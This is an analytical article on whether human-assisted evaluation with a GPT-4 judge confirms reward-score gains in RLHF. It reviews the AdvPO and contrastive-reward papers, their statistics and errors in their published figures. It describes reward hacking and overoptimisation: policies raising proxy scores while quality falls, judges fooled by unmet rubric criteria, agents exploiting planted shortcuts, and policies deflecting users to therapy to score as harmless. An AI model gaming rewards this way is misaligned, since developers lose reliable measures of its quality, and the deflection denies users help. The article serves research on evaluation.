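# Can human-assisted evaluation confirm the gains that reward scores report in language-model alignment?

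## What reward scores measure and why they need checking

Developers first train a large language model to predict text in a vast body of documents, which makes it fluent but not very useful as an assistant. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a raw model that responds to "What is the capital of France?" with more questions of the same kind. Developers therefore train the model further, and the best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a second model learns to assign numerical scores that predict their choices, and the language model learns to produce responses that score highly.

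Developers use the reward score in place of human judgement because people cannot read every response that a model produces during training. If training raises the average score from 1 to 3, the scoring model is giving the responses higher scores, but the responses may not be better. To check whether they are, researchers have human raters, other language models, or both evaluate them.

### From example responses to a trained policy

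The usual pipeline has four stages. Developers begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example responses. They start the later stages from the resulting model, called the supervised baseline or SFT model, and measure progress against it. Next, they collect preferences by having the model generate two responses to the same prompt and asking a person to pick the better one. According to Lambert, InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following model of 2022, used about 10,000 examples for the first stage and 33,000 prompts for the comparisons.

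Those comparisons train the reward model. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, built theirs by taking the supervised baseline and adding a final layer that outputs a single number. To connect such numbers with human choices, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired contests. If responses A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a person prefers A is

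$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Scores of 2 and 1 imply a 73% chance that the person prefers the first response, and a difference of 3 implies a 95% chance. Only the difference matters, so scores of 102 and 101 also imply 73%, and the scale has no natural zero. Stiennon and colleagues set one by shifting the scores so that the human-written summaries in their dataset averaged 0.

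Training adjusts the reward model so that the choices people made become probable under this formula. Each comparison adds a loss of $-\log P$, where $P$ is the probability the model gave to the response the person chose. If the model gave one response a 73% probability, the loss is 0.31 if the person chose that response and 1.31 if they chose the other. Accuracy and usefulness affect the loss only as far as they influenced the person's choice, so the score is a prediction of what a rater will choose. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that reward models trained only on helpfulness comparisons predicted the frequency of human choices very well. They also found significant failures once training pushed scores much higher.

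The last stage is reinforcement learning. The language model, now called the policy, generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\ y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

Here $x$ is a prompt from the set $D$, $y$ is a response that the policy $\pi$ generates, $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over prompts and responses. The second term penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally the supervised baseline. The KL divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far the policy's output distribution has moved, and $\beta$ sets the penalty's weight. In practice, the trainer subtracts $\beta\log[\pi(y|x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)]$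 from each response's score. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a response that is twenty times as likely under the policy as under the reference model loses 0.3 points.

Stiennon and colleagues use the penalty to keep the policy from collapsing onto a single type of output and to keep its responses close to those the reward model was trained on. How much the penalty restrains the policy varies widely between runs. Bai and colleagues set the coefficient at 0.001, and the divergence was typically below 100, so the penalty was typically less than a tenth of a point. They thought it might be wholly unnecessary.

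### Two datasets: Reddit summaries and assistant dialogue

Much of the research on checking rewards uses one of two collections of human comparisons. The first, Reddit TL;DR ("too long; didn't read"), is based on Reddit posts and the summaries their posters wrote. Stiennon and colleagues filtered about three million posts down to 123,169, keeping only those with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens (words or fragments of words) so that length would distort judgements less. They released 64,832 human comparisons of summaries. They define a good summary as one that faithfully conveys the post to someone who can read only the summary.

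Anthropic's HH ("helpful and harmless") dataset comes from conversations in which crowdworkers chatted with a language model and saw two candidate replies at each turn. In the helpfulness task, they chose the more helpful and honest reply. In the harmlessness task, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the *more harmful* reply, which developers then treat as the rejected one. Bai and colleagues describe a collection of roughly 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons. It has no ties and leaves out every case in which the worker expressed only the weakest available preference.

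The two datasets differ in how easily raters can find mistakes. Raters comparing summaries have the original post and can, with some patience, find every mistake, while raters comparing replies about medicine or history would have to look things up. Bai and colleagues told their workers that lying isn't helpful but did not expect them to do much fact-checking, and the workers often preferred replies with broken web links.

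### Proxy reward, rater verdict and true quality

Checking reward scores involves three quantities. The *proxy reward* is the score that training maximises. The *rater verdict* is the choice a person makes under working conditions, with particular instructions, limited time and whatever sources are available. *True quality* is how well the response serves its purpose, whether or not anybody notices. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, distinguish only the true objective and the proxy reward, and call the difference between them the proxy gap. Checking also requires treating the rater verdict separately, because it supplied the data for the reward model and most later checks rely on it too.

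An invented example shows how the three differ. A tenant writes a long post saying that her landlord has kept her deposit, that she never signed an inventory of the flat's condition, and that she is wondering about small-claims court. The policy's first summary of the post scores 1. Further training might replace it with any of the other three summaries.

| Summary | Proxy reward | Hurried rater, compared with the first summary | True quality |
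|---|---|---|---|
| "Landlord kept my deposit after I moved out. Should I go to small-claims court?" | 1 | – | Adequate |
| "Landlord kept my deposit after I moved out and still has my deposit. Should I go to small-claims court or not go?" | 2 | Worse | Slightly worse |
| "Landlord illegally kept my deposit after I moved out. Should I go to small-claims court?" | 1 | Better | Worse: the post does not say this |
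| "Landlord kept my deposit, though I signed no inventory. Should I go to small-claims court?" | 1 | Tie | Better: the detail may decide the case |

The padded summary gains a point because this imaginary reward model favours length. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives it a predicted 73% chance of beating the original, but the rater sees the added text as mere padding. The rater prefers the version with "illegally" because the word sounds definite. The missing inventory is the most useful addition, but it changes neither the score nor the rater's verdict.

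Published work has examples of each of these separations. Stiennon and colleagues had labellers make small edits that improved summaries. When the edits also shortened the summary, human evaluators preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, while the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. They also describe an earlier project in which labellers were satisfied with summaries that the researchers thought were fairly poor. *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment* (Kim and Seo, 2024) cites evidence that crowd workers often judge by surface properties such as conciseness and specificity, while experts look at factuality and completeness. In a test case that Bai and colleagues reproduce, one reply to a question about American presidential elections admits ignorance, and the other gives a polished explanation with the wrong number of electors. Their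 reward models strongly favoured the polished reply.

True quality is the hardest of the three to define. For summaries, Stiennon and colleagues defined it by their own judgement and trained labellers to match. They doubted that this would work for tasks on which people disagree about what good behaviour is. Such tasks are common in open-ended dialogue. Quality is easier to define for questions with known answers, because the ground truth doesn't depend on the rater.

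### Overoptimisation

A flawed reward model can still be useful if better responses tend to score higher, but optimising against it can lead to *overoptimisation*, which means training past the point where a higher proxy reward still goes with better responses. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, treat this as a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure. Lambert distinguishes it from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimised policy may earn high scores even on new prompts, and the fault lies in what the scores reward.

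Part of the effect is plain statistics. Suppose that the proxy reward equals true quality plus an independent random error, and that both follow normal distributions. Picking out high-scoring responses then also picks out lucky errors. Gao and colleagues show that, on average, the share of a score advantage that reflects true quality is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{error})}$$

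If quality and error vary equally, a response that scores 2 points above average is on average only 1 point better. Under these assumptions, true quality still rises with the score, but more slowly. If quality falls as the score rises, there must be another cause.

The most likely cause is that reinforcement learning drives the policy towards types of response that were rare in the comparisons, where the reward model has had little to learn from. Bai and colleagues encountered this early on, when many of their policies recommended therapy or professional help to any user who expressed the slightest displeasure. Refusals and deflections earned excellent harmlessness scores but made for a poor assistant. Stiennon and colleagues optimised so far that the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with human preferences.

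Measuring such declines with human raters is expensive, so many experiments simulate the raters. Gao and colleagues used a large "gold" reward model to generate preference labels, trained smaller proxy models on those labels, and then tracked both scores. In that setting, the gold score is correct by definition. Outside it, a gold reward model only predicts raters' judgments, and a policy that scores well on it may still state falsehoods.

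### What a check could measure

According to Bai and colleagues, the rigorous test is to save copies of the policy at several points in training and have crowdworkers compare the copies' responses, but this is slow and expensive. A cheaper substitute is an *automated judge*, a language model used to pick the better of two responses, though judges also make errors. *Human-assisted evaluation* uses the judge for comparisons on which it is consistent and human raters for the rest.

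Results of such comparisons often take the form of a *net win rate*, the percentage of comparisons won minus the percentage lost, with ties counting as zero. The technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, compares two search methods on 168 hard factual questions. One method won 102 comparisons, lost 33 and tied 33, for a win rate of 60.7% and a net win rate of 41 points. If the 33 ties had been losses, the net win rate would have been about 21 points.

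Which of the three quantities a check must measure to confirm a reported gain depends on what the developer claims. A fair sample of new human comparisons can settle a claim that people prefer the new model, because that claim is about rater verdicts. The same comparisons support a claim about true quality, such as that the new model gives better answers, only as far as the raters can tell which answers are better. The check is particularly weak when its raters resemble those who supplied the training data. If both groups favour replies with impressive links and neither clicks on them, the reward model will learn to score such links highly, the policy will learn to produce them, and the check will show an improvement even if the links are dead. Lambert offers the rule of thumb that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while AI-generated preference data has low noise and high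 bias. The example of the links suggests that this rule somewhat understates the bias in human data.

### Rewards from written rubrics

Besides the classic reward model, developers have increasingly used rubrics to produce scores since late 2024, according to Lambert. A rubric is a list of written criteria for a particular prompt, which a judge model applies to each response. The method suits questions that have no single checkable answer. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), an early paper on the method, a language model writes the criteria and sorts them into essential, important and optional ones, plus common pitfalls, each with a weight.

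Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compute the reward by dividing the weight of the criteria a response meets by the total weight of all the criteria. If a medical question has criteria worth 5, 3 and 2, a response that meets only the first two earns 0.8. If a criterion describes a fault, the response earns its weight by avoiding that fault. The policy then trains on this score much as before, with the same objective and KL penalty (Shan and Shao, 2026, *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*).

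So the score remains a proxy. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models the judge's score as the sum of true reward, bias, and random noise, where the bias includes preferences for things like long or flattering responses. Averaging many scores reduces the noise but not the bias, and training can raise the score by producing more of what the judge is biased toward.

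Mahmoud and colleagues found two ways that reward scores can mislead. They trained a model on medical and science questions and had a panel of three stronger models from different developers score its responses with the same rubrics. When a weak judge supplied the training reward, that reward climbed sharply while the panel's scores levelled off, because the weak judge credited criteria that the responses did not meet. A stronger training judge removed most of this discrepancy, but judges working without the rubric still preferred the model from before reward training. The trained model's responses had become more complete, which the rubrics rewarded, but also less accurate, less concise and less relevant. All of these judges were language models, and Mahmoud and colleagues describe their panel as a stronger reference, not as ground truth.

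## The protocol in which people settle what an automated judge cannot

Two papers from 2024 describe human-assisted evaluation in detail. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ton and colleagues) used it to test AdvPO, a training method that discounts rewards for unfamiliar responses. *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues) used it to test a method that rewards a response for improving on the supervised baseline's responses. The papers share three authors, and ByteDance researchers worked on both, so neither independently tests the other's protocol.

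Both teams used OpenAI's GPT-4 as the automated judge and found that its verdicts sometimes conflicted when they swapped the order of the two responses.

### From two automated verdicts to a human majority

The protocol has four steps for each pair of responses:

1. GPT-4 reads the prompt and both responses, writes a short explanation, and picks the first response, the second, or a tie.
2. The researchers put the same question to GPT-4 again with the responses in the opposite order.
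3. If GPT-4 prefers the same response both times, that verdict is final.
4. In all other cases, three people compare the responses and the majority decides.

The fourth step covers ties as well as contradictions. GPT-4 can give three answers in each order, which makes nine combinations, and seven of them go to the raters.

This division of labour works only if the judge is usually right when it is consistent. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), which counted contradictory verdicts as ties, gives some support for this. GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 66% of votes when ties were included and on 85% when they were excluded. *Edit Recommendation* (2026), which tests whether language models can predict a user's next editing request, provides more direct evidence. Its judge voted three times on each of 100 pairs. A human annotator agreed with the judge on 95% of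 the pairs with unanimous votes and on 50% of those with split votes, though only four pairs were split.

*BAITBENCH* (2026) used two judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT 5.4, to assess whether AI agents had exploited shortcuts planted in machine-learning tasks. The researchers also collected 31 human labels, mostly on difficult cases. When the judges agreed, the human label matched theirs in 18 of 23 cases. A protocol that accepted any verdict the judges agreed on would have let the other five stand. The judges' error rate over all cases was probably lower, since the labeled cases were unusually hard.

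The position swap also exposes only position bias. Suppose GPT-4 compares the plain summary of the tenant's post about her deposit with the one that wrongly adds "illegally". If it picks whichever summary comes first, the pair goes to people, who can consult the post. But if it is biased toward the definite-sounding word, it will pick the false summary in both orders, and nobody will look at the pair. The swap would also miss a bias toward longer responses.

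In the human stage, three raters with three options can each choose a different one, and neither paper has a rule for that. *HonestLLM* (2024), which also collected three labels per pair, had people label the pair again if no two agreed. *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (2026) awards a win only if at least two of three raters explicitly prefer the same side. The choice of rule could matter because many of the pairs that reach people are close. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), 63% of the pairs on which five raters disagreed were split between a tie and a decisive verdict. Such raters may agree about the responses and differ only on how large a difference deserves a win.

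### What the raters were told

The two papers give raters the same instructions. For dialogue, raters consider helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and the last two take precedence. A truthful response is accurate and doesn't mislead. A harmless one avoids harm to people, property, the environment and institutions, and shows no bias against groups. If a user tries to elicit something harmful, the model should refuse, ideally with an explanation. For helpfulness, raters should favour responses that are more comprehensive, have richer and more relevant arguments, and keep a friendly tone.

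For summaries, raters check that the most important points of the post are included, with no vital detail missing and nothing irrelevant added. They should prefer the more concise summary if it captures everything essential, and they consider fluency and grammar. They may declare a tie in either task.

GPT-4 and the human raters worked from different instructions. Zhang and colleagues' dialogue prompt asks GPT-4 to choose the more helpful and harmless response and to disregard length, but it doesn't mention truthfulness. Nor do the separate prompts that Shen and colleagues wrote for helpfulness and harmlessness. So if GPT-4 consistently preferred a fluent falsehood to an admission of ignorance, the falsehood would win, and the raters whose instructions put truth above helpfulness would never see the pair.

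Shen and colleagues also checked the raters' work by examining a random 30% of the labelled samples in each verification period. They accepted a rater's labels only if the rater's accuracy on their gold-standard items exceeded 90%. Otherwise, they collected new labels until the rater met the threshold. This should catch careless work, but it may also filter out careful raters who read close cases differently from the researchers, and many of the pairs that reach people are close. Zhang and colleagues describe no equivalent check, and neither paper reports how often the three raters agreed.

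### AdvPO: training against a pessimistic reward

AdvPO is based on the idea that a reward model is least reliable on responses unlike those in its training comparisons. The last layer of the reward model turns a prompt and response into a list of numbers, the embedding $e$, and the score is a weighted sum of those numbers. Zhang and colleagues estimate the uncertainty of a score as

$$U = b\sqrt{e^{\top} M_D^{-1} e}$$

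where the matrix $M_D$ summarises the embeddings of all the training comparisons and $b$ sets the degree of caution. Suppose that embeddings have only two numbers, and that $M_D$ has 100 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere because the training data covered the first feature much better. A response with embedding (1, 0) then has an uncertainty of $0.1b$, and one with embedding (0, 1) has an uncertainty of $0.5b$. The proof behind the formula assumes an infinitely wide network, so for a real reward model it is an approximation.

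Earlier methods subtracted a penalty from the reward of each uncertain response. AdvPO instead searches the weights that are plausible given the training data for those that give the policy the smallest average advantage over a set of reference responses. It then trains the policy to do well even under those weights. This is less pessimistic than penalising every response separately, because the uncertainties of different responses can partly cancel out. The reference responses can be any acceptable answers, such as ones people have marked as good.

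The main opponent was a policy trained on the ordinary reward with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF. Both policies started from LLaMA 7B, a small open model from Meta. The human-assisted evaluation used 200 prompts from the HH dataset and 100 from TL;DR.

| Policy | Opponent | HH: win / tie / loss (%) | Net | TL;DR: win / tie / loss (%) | Net |
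|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPO | PPO | 31 / 49 / 20 | +11 | 75 / 7 / 18 | +57 |
| AdvPO | PPO with reference responses | 35.5 / 39.5 / 25 | +10.5 | 55 / 6 / 39 | +16 |
| AdvPO | AdvPO without reference responses | 36.5 / 33 / 30.5 | +6 | 74 / 9 / 17 | +57 |
| AdvPO without reference responses | PPO | 36 / 35 / 29 | +7 | 45 / 11 / 39 | +6 |

The percentages in the last TL;DR result add up to only 95%, and the paper reports a difference of 10.0 where subtraction gives 10.5. The team ran the labelling only once because of the cost.

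This protocol sends all of GPT-4's ties to people, so people decided every final tie. They must therefore have decided at least 98 of the 200 dialogue comparisons between AdvPO and PPO. For summaries, the same reasoning gives a minimum of only 7 out of 100.

Much of the large gain on summaries seems to come from the reference responses. Without them, AdvPO beat PPO by 6 points, a margin that could easily be chance on 100 prompts. When PPO had them too, AdvPO's lead fell from 57 points to 16. The evaluation is good evidence that GPT-4 and the raters preferred the complete method's summaries, but much weaker evidence that caution about uncertain rewards was the reason.

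### The reward curves come from different models

Zhang and colleagues, who present AdvPO as a remedy for overoptimisation, showed overoptimisation itself only in a simulation. Their setup resembled that of Gao and colleagues, with gold reward models of 13 billion parameters and proxy reward models of 7 billion. They also mislabelled 30% of the pairs at random and set the KL coefficient to zero to provoke the most severe overoptimisation. The proxy reward climbed under PPO while the gold reward began to fall. With AdvPO, the gold reward stayed high and the policy stayed closer to its starting point.

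The human-assisted evaluation judged different policies. Their reward models were trained on real human comparisons, and the policies were trained with a KL coefficient of 0.05 and half the learning rate. Zhang and colleagues report win rates for these policies but no reward curves, so we can't tell whether PPO had a higher proxy reward than AdvPO when its responses lost, which would be a clear case of a misleading score.

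The choice of checkpoints, the copies of a policy saved during training, further complicates the comparison. For PPO, the team kept the checkpoint with the highest reward on validation prompts. For AdvPO, they chose one with a high reward and no continuous increase in uncertainty. If the proxy reward is misleading, the checkpoint with the highest reward is likely to be overoptimised. Some of AdvPO's lead may therefore come from a better rule for choosing checkpoints, which PPO could also have used, since the uncertainty estimate works with any trained reward model.

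The uncertainty estimate is part of AdvPO, and a developer without it might well choose the checkpoint with the highest reward, so the comparison is reasonable for someone choosing between two complete methods. But to test whether AdvPO's training objective helps, the team would have had to select both policies by the same rule.

The evaluation also does not compare AdvPO with the supervised baseline from which both AdvPO and PPO started. If PPO made that model worse, AdvPO could have beaten PPO merely by doing less damage. The results therefore rank the reward-training methods but do not show whether any of them improved on the baseline.

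### Contrastive rewards: five readings of one method

Shen and colleagues did include the supervised baseline. Before reinforcement learning begins, the baseline generates several responses to each training prompt, and the reward model scores them. During training, their method subtracts the baseline's average score for that prompt from the score of the policy's response to get a contrastive reward. If the baseline averages 3 on an easy prompt and the policy's response scores 3.5, the contrastive reward is 0.5. If the baseline averages −1 on a harder prompt, a response that scores 0.5 gets a contrastive reward of 1.5.

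The method is also meant to reduce the influence of prompts on which the reward model is unreliable. In a simplified analysis where rewards are 0 or 1 and errors are independent, the expected contrastive reward is proportional to $1-c_0-c_1$. Here $c_0$ is the chance that the reward model approves a bad response, and $c_1$ is the chance that it rejects a good one. With both error rates at 10%, the factor is 0.8, and with both at 40%, it falls to 0.2.

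The team compared the method with the supervised baseline, with PPO, and with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on human comparisons without a separate reward model. They evaluated the results with two outside reward models, UltraRM-13B and PairRM, as well as with GPT-4 alone and with the human-assisted protocol. On HH, the evaluators gave very different impressions of the lead over PPO:

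| Evaluator | HH prompts | Win (%) | Tie (%) | Loss (%) | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraRM-13B | Both kinds | 54.4 | – | 45.6 | +8.8 |
| PairRM | Both kinds | 77.2 | – | 22.8 | +54.4 |
| GPT-4 alone | Harmlessness | 21.7 | 67.6 | 10.7 | +11.0 |
| GPT-4 alone | Helpfulness | 20.6 | 68.6 | 10.8 | +9.8 |
| Human-assisted | Harmlessness | 32.4 | 52.9 | 14.7 | +17.7 |
| Human-assisted | Helpfulness, main results | 58.0 | 7.0 | 35.0 | +23.0 |
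| Human-assisted | Helpfulness, repeated in a later table | 48.0 | 22.5 | 29.5 | +18.5 |

The paper reports only win rates for the reward models, so their losses in the table assume no ties. Both reward models were trained on UltraFeedback, but they rank the opponents differently. On HH, PPO was the hardest of the three to beat according to UltraRM and the easiest according to PairRM. A developer who used only one of them could have reported either a marginal gain or a very large one, depending on the choice. The human-assisted results are closer to UltraRM's.

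A fifth evaluation used MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions for which a language model scores the answers. Shen and colleagues trained another model, Mistral 7B, for this test, which scored 6.90 with contrastive rewards and 6.88 with ordinary PPO.

### How the human decisions changed the result

For summaries, the human decisions halved the contrastive policy's net gain over the supervised baseline, from 58 points to 29. GPT-4 alone gave the policy 61 wins, 36 ties and 3 losses out of 100. The human-assisted verdict was 61 wins, 7 ties and 32 losses.

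Subtracting one result from the other shows how the raters voted. In the GPT-4-only results, Shen and colleagues counted every contradiction as a tie, so the tie rate is also the share of pairs that the protocol sends to people. The raters received 36 pairs and preferred the baseline's summary in 29, called 7 ties, and never preferred the contrastive policy's summary. The same subtraction works for other comparisons:

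| Comparison | Sent to raters (%) | Contrastive policy preferred | Tie | Opponent preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, against baseline | 36.0 | 0.0 | 7.0 | 29.0 |
| TL;DR, against DPO | 56.0 | 27.0 | 7.0 | 22.0 |
| HH helpfulness, against baseline | 51.9 | 25.5 | 11.7 | 14.7 |
| HH harmlessness, against PPO | 67.6 | 10.7 | 52.9 | 4.0 |
| PKU safety dataset, against baseline | 47.7 | 9.3 | 22.7 | 15.6 |

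All figures are percentages of the full set of pairs. People decided between 36% and 69% of the pairs in the paper's twelve comparisons, so the term "human-assisted" understates their share. Their decisions mostly increased the policy's lead on HH, but reduced it against all three opponents on the PKU dataset, a collection of safety-related dialogues.

The zero in the first row is strange. Raters preferred the contrastive policy to DPO in almost half of the contested summaries, so one would expect them to prefer it to the baseline in at least a few. They may have found the baseline's summaries better whenever GPT-4 gave no clear verdict, or somebody may have copied the 61 from one row to the other by mistake.

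Shen and colleagues present the agreement between their GPT-4 and human results as support for the method. Much of that agreement is built in, because the human-assisted verdict includes every consistent GPT-4 verdict unchanged. If raters decide $w$ percent of all pairs for the policy and $l$ percent against it, then

$$\text{net}_{\text{assisted}} = \text{net}_{\text{GPT-4}} + w - l$$

Since $w$ and $l$ together can't exceed GPT-4's tie rate, the human raters can reverse the overall result only if the tie rate is larger than GPT-4's net win rate. For summaries against the baseline, the tie rate was 36% and the net win rate was 58%. Even if the raters had preferred the baseline in every pair they saw, the contrastive policy would still have won by 22 points.

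The paper labels these figures "Human" in its main results, which makes the two evaluations look more independent than they are. A later table repeats some of these figures under the more accurate label "Human w/ GPT-4". The raters' own decisions are better evidence of what people thought, but they can't replace a fully human evaluation either, because the pairs GPT-4 can't settle are not a random sample of all pairs.

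### Errors in the published figures

Several of the results can't be correct as printed:

- The GPT-4 result for harmlessness against the baseline, 57.9/38.2/7.8, adds up to 103.9%.
- The human-assisted result for TL;DR against PPO, 59/13/31, adds up to 103%, and the same figures appear in two tables.
- The helpfulness result against PPO is 58/7/35 in one table and 48/22.5/29.5 in another.
- UltraRM's win rate for TL;DR against PPO is 74% in one table and 80% in another.

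In the helpfulness conflict, the second version (48/22.5/29.5) is probably right. The first (58/7/35) is identical to the TL;DR result against DPO, which suggests a copying error. The paper gives the number of helpfulness prompts as 100, but its other human-assisted results for helpfulness fit 102. For instance, 68 wins, 12 ties and 22 losses out of 102 match the result against the baseline to within a tenth of a percentage point. The second version also fits 102 prompts, with 49 wins, 23 ties and 30 losses, but the first does not. Using the second version would lower the lead over PPO from 23 points to 18.5.

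The test of how many baseline responses the method needs has a more serious problem. The table's heading gives the order as win, lose, tie, but most of its figures make sense only as win, tie, loss. Read that way, the contrastive policy lost to PPO on summaries by 3 points with one baseline response per prompt (42/13/45) and by 15 points with three (34/17/49). The paper marks both differences as gains and reports a noticeable improvement with three responses. Either the two signs are wrong or the wins and losses in those rows were swapped. If the signs are wrong, the 28-point lead with five responses looks much less secure.

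Shen and colleagues summarise their human evaluation results as a margin of about 20% over PPO. The net win rates they report average 18.7 points over the four tasks, ranging from 6.1 on the PKU dataset to 28 on TL;DR, but the TL;DR figure comes from the row whose percentages add up to 103%.

### What later papers changed

Researchers have since rearranged the protocol's parts in several ways, and newer models have replaced GPT-4 as the judge. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, cite AdvPO and contrastive rewards and address the same problem. Their method also compares each response's reward with that of a reference response, and limits the result to between 0 and 1 so that extreme scores bring little extra benefit. They used DeepSeek-V3 to compare each policy with the supervised baseline.

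Because the evaluation needed no paid human labels, it could cover ten checkpoints per training method and plot the win rate beside the proxy reward of the same policy. The AdvPO experiments lacked this comparison. Under ordinary PPO, the proxy reward kept rising while the win rate fell. After one pass through the training data, the PPO policy had a length-adjusted win rate of 0.1% on a standard set of instructions, compared with 70.8% for the policy trained with the new method. However, every win rate on the curve comes from an automated judge.

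*Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu et al., 2025) applies the routing idea to training. A fast reward model scores most responses, and the uncertain cases go to a stronger, more expensive language model. *Aligner* (2024) divided the work differently. GPT-4 gave a preliminary verdict with its reasoning, people verified it, and inspectors spot-checked the work. This lets people correct the judge's consistent mistakes, but reading its argument before they decide may sway them.

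A common arrangement in 2026 is to let an automated judge decide every case and to have people label a sample as a test of the judge:

| Study | Automated judge | Human check |
|---|---|---|
| *AMA-Bench* (2026), on the memory of AI agents | Qwen3-32B | 300 answers; the judge was right on 92.7% |
| *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) | Gemini-3 Flash, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast | Two annotators, with separate samples of 102 and 101 claims |
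| *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), on undesirable behaviour in AI responses | A language model applying a rubric | 90 responses; 86.7% agreement with the judge, against 88.9% between people |

In this arrangement, the human labels measure the judge's reliability but don't change the results. In the 2024 protocol, the human labels change the results but can't measure how reliable the judge is when it is consistent.

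*Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026) combines the two. Six automated judges grade translations of ordinary language into formal logic, and human labels are used both to test the judges and to override them on every audited item. The study's measure of agreement between judges excludes items already decided by a fixed rule, because these would "trivially inflate agreement". The human audit also found a mistake that the judges shared in two cases, where they had taken a stricter view of a translation that human annotators, after initially disagreeing, discussed and judged faithful. The 2024 protocol would have let such a verdict stand if it was consistent.

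## What a verdict mixed from judge and human labels estimates

The 2024 protocol produces a net win rate, such as the 11 points by which AdvPO beat ordinary PPO on dialogue. That figure could be wrong because 200 prompts are a small sample, or because nobody reviewed the pairs on which GPT-4 was consistent. More prompts would reduce the sampling error but not the judge's error.

### The standard error of a net win rate

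To measure the sampling error, let a win count as +1, a tie as 0 and a loss as −1. The net win rate $d$ is the average of these values, so if $w$ and $l$ are the shares of wins and losses, $d = w - l$. A win and a loss both have a square of 1, which makes the variance of a single comparison $w + l - d^2$. With $n$ independent comparisons, the standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE}(d)=\sqrt{\frac{w+l-d^2}{n}}$$

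A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. On HH, AdvPO won 31% and lost 20% of its 200 comparisons with PPO, a lead of 11 points. The standard error is 5.0 points, so the interval runs from about 1 to 21 points. On TL;DR, it won 75% and lost 18% of 100 comparisons, a lead of 57 points with an interval of about 42 to 72. The lead on summaries is too large to be chance, but the lead on dialogue could be anything from negligible to substantial.

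Zhang and colleagues also tested three versions of the older penalty for uncertain responses. The first used AdvPO's uncertainty estimate, the second measured disagreement among three small reward models, and the third measured disagreement among five adapters, which are small trainable additions to a shared model.

| Policy | Opponent | HH: net (95% interval) | TL;DR: net (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
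| AdvPO | PPO | +11 (1 to 21) | +57 (42 to 72) |
| AdvPO | PPO with reference responses | +10.5 (−0.2 to 21) | +16 (−3 to 35) |
| AdvPO | AdvPO without reference responses | +6 (−5 to 17) | +57 (42 to 72) |
| AdvPO | Penalty, AdvPO's estimate | +11.5 (1 to 22) | +37 (19 to 55) |
| AdvPO | Penalty, three reward models | +12.5 (1 to 24) | +57 (41 to 73) |
| AdvPO | Penalty, five adapters | +46.5 (36 to 57) | +68 (54 to 82) |
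| AdvPO without reference responses | PPO | +7 (−4 to 18) | +6 (−12 to 24) |
| Penalty, AdvPO's estimate | PPO | +6.5 (−4 to 17) | +20 (3 to 37) |
| Penalty, AdvPO's estimate | Penalty, three reward models | +8.5 (−3 to 20) | +38 (21 to 55) |

Seven of the eighteen intervals include zero, and five of those are on HH. Three more HH intervals exclude zero by only about a point, and with this many comparisons one would expect an occasional false positive.

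The results against PPO with reference responses matter most for AdvPO's central idea, but neither lead is clearly above zero by itself. Pooling the two datasets, with more weight on the more precise result, gives a lead of 12 points, with an interval of 3 to 21. When neither policy had reference responses, the pooled lead was 7 points, with an interval of −3 to 16. AdvPO's caution probably helped somewhat, though the different rules for choosing checkpoints could also explain a lead of this size.

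These intervals cover only random variation in which prompts were sampled and how the raters voted on them. An AdvPO policy trained with a different random seed might do noticeably better or worse, and the formula has no term for that variation.

### How many comparisons are enough

A researcher planning an evaluation needs to know its *power*, the probability that it will detect a real difference of a given size. By convention, 80% is adequate. The number of comparisons needed for 80% power at the usual 5% significance level is approximately

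$$n\approx\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(w+l)}{d^2}\approx\frac{7.85\,(w+l)}{d^2}$$

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the desired power. The formula leaves out the $d^2$ term in the variance, so it slightly overestimates the number of comparisons needed. If half the comparisons are ties, detecting a true net difference of 10 points takes about 390 comparisons, and detecting 5 points takes about 1,570. If only a tenth are ties, the numbers rise to about 710 and 2,830.

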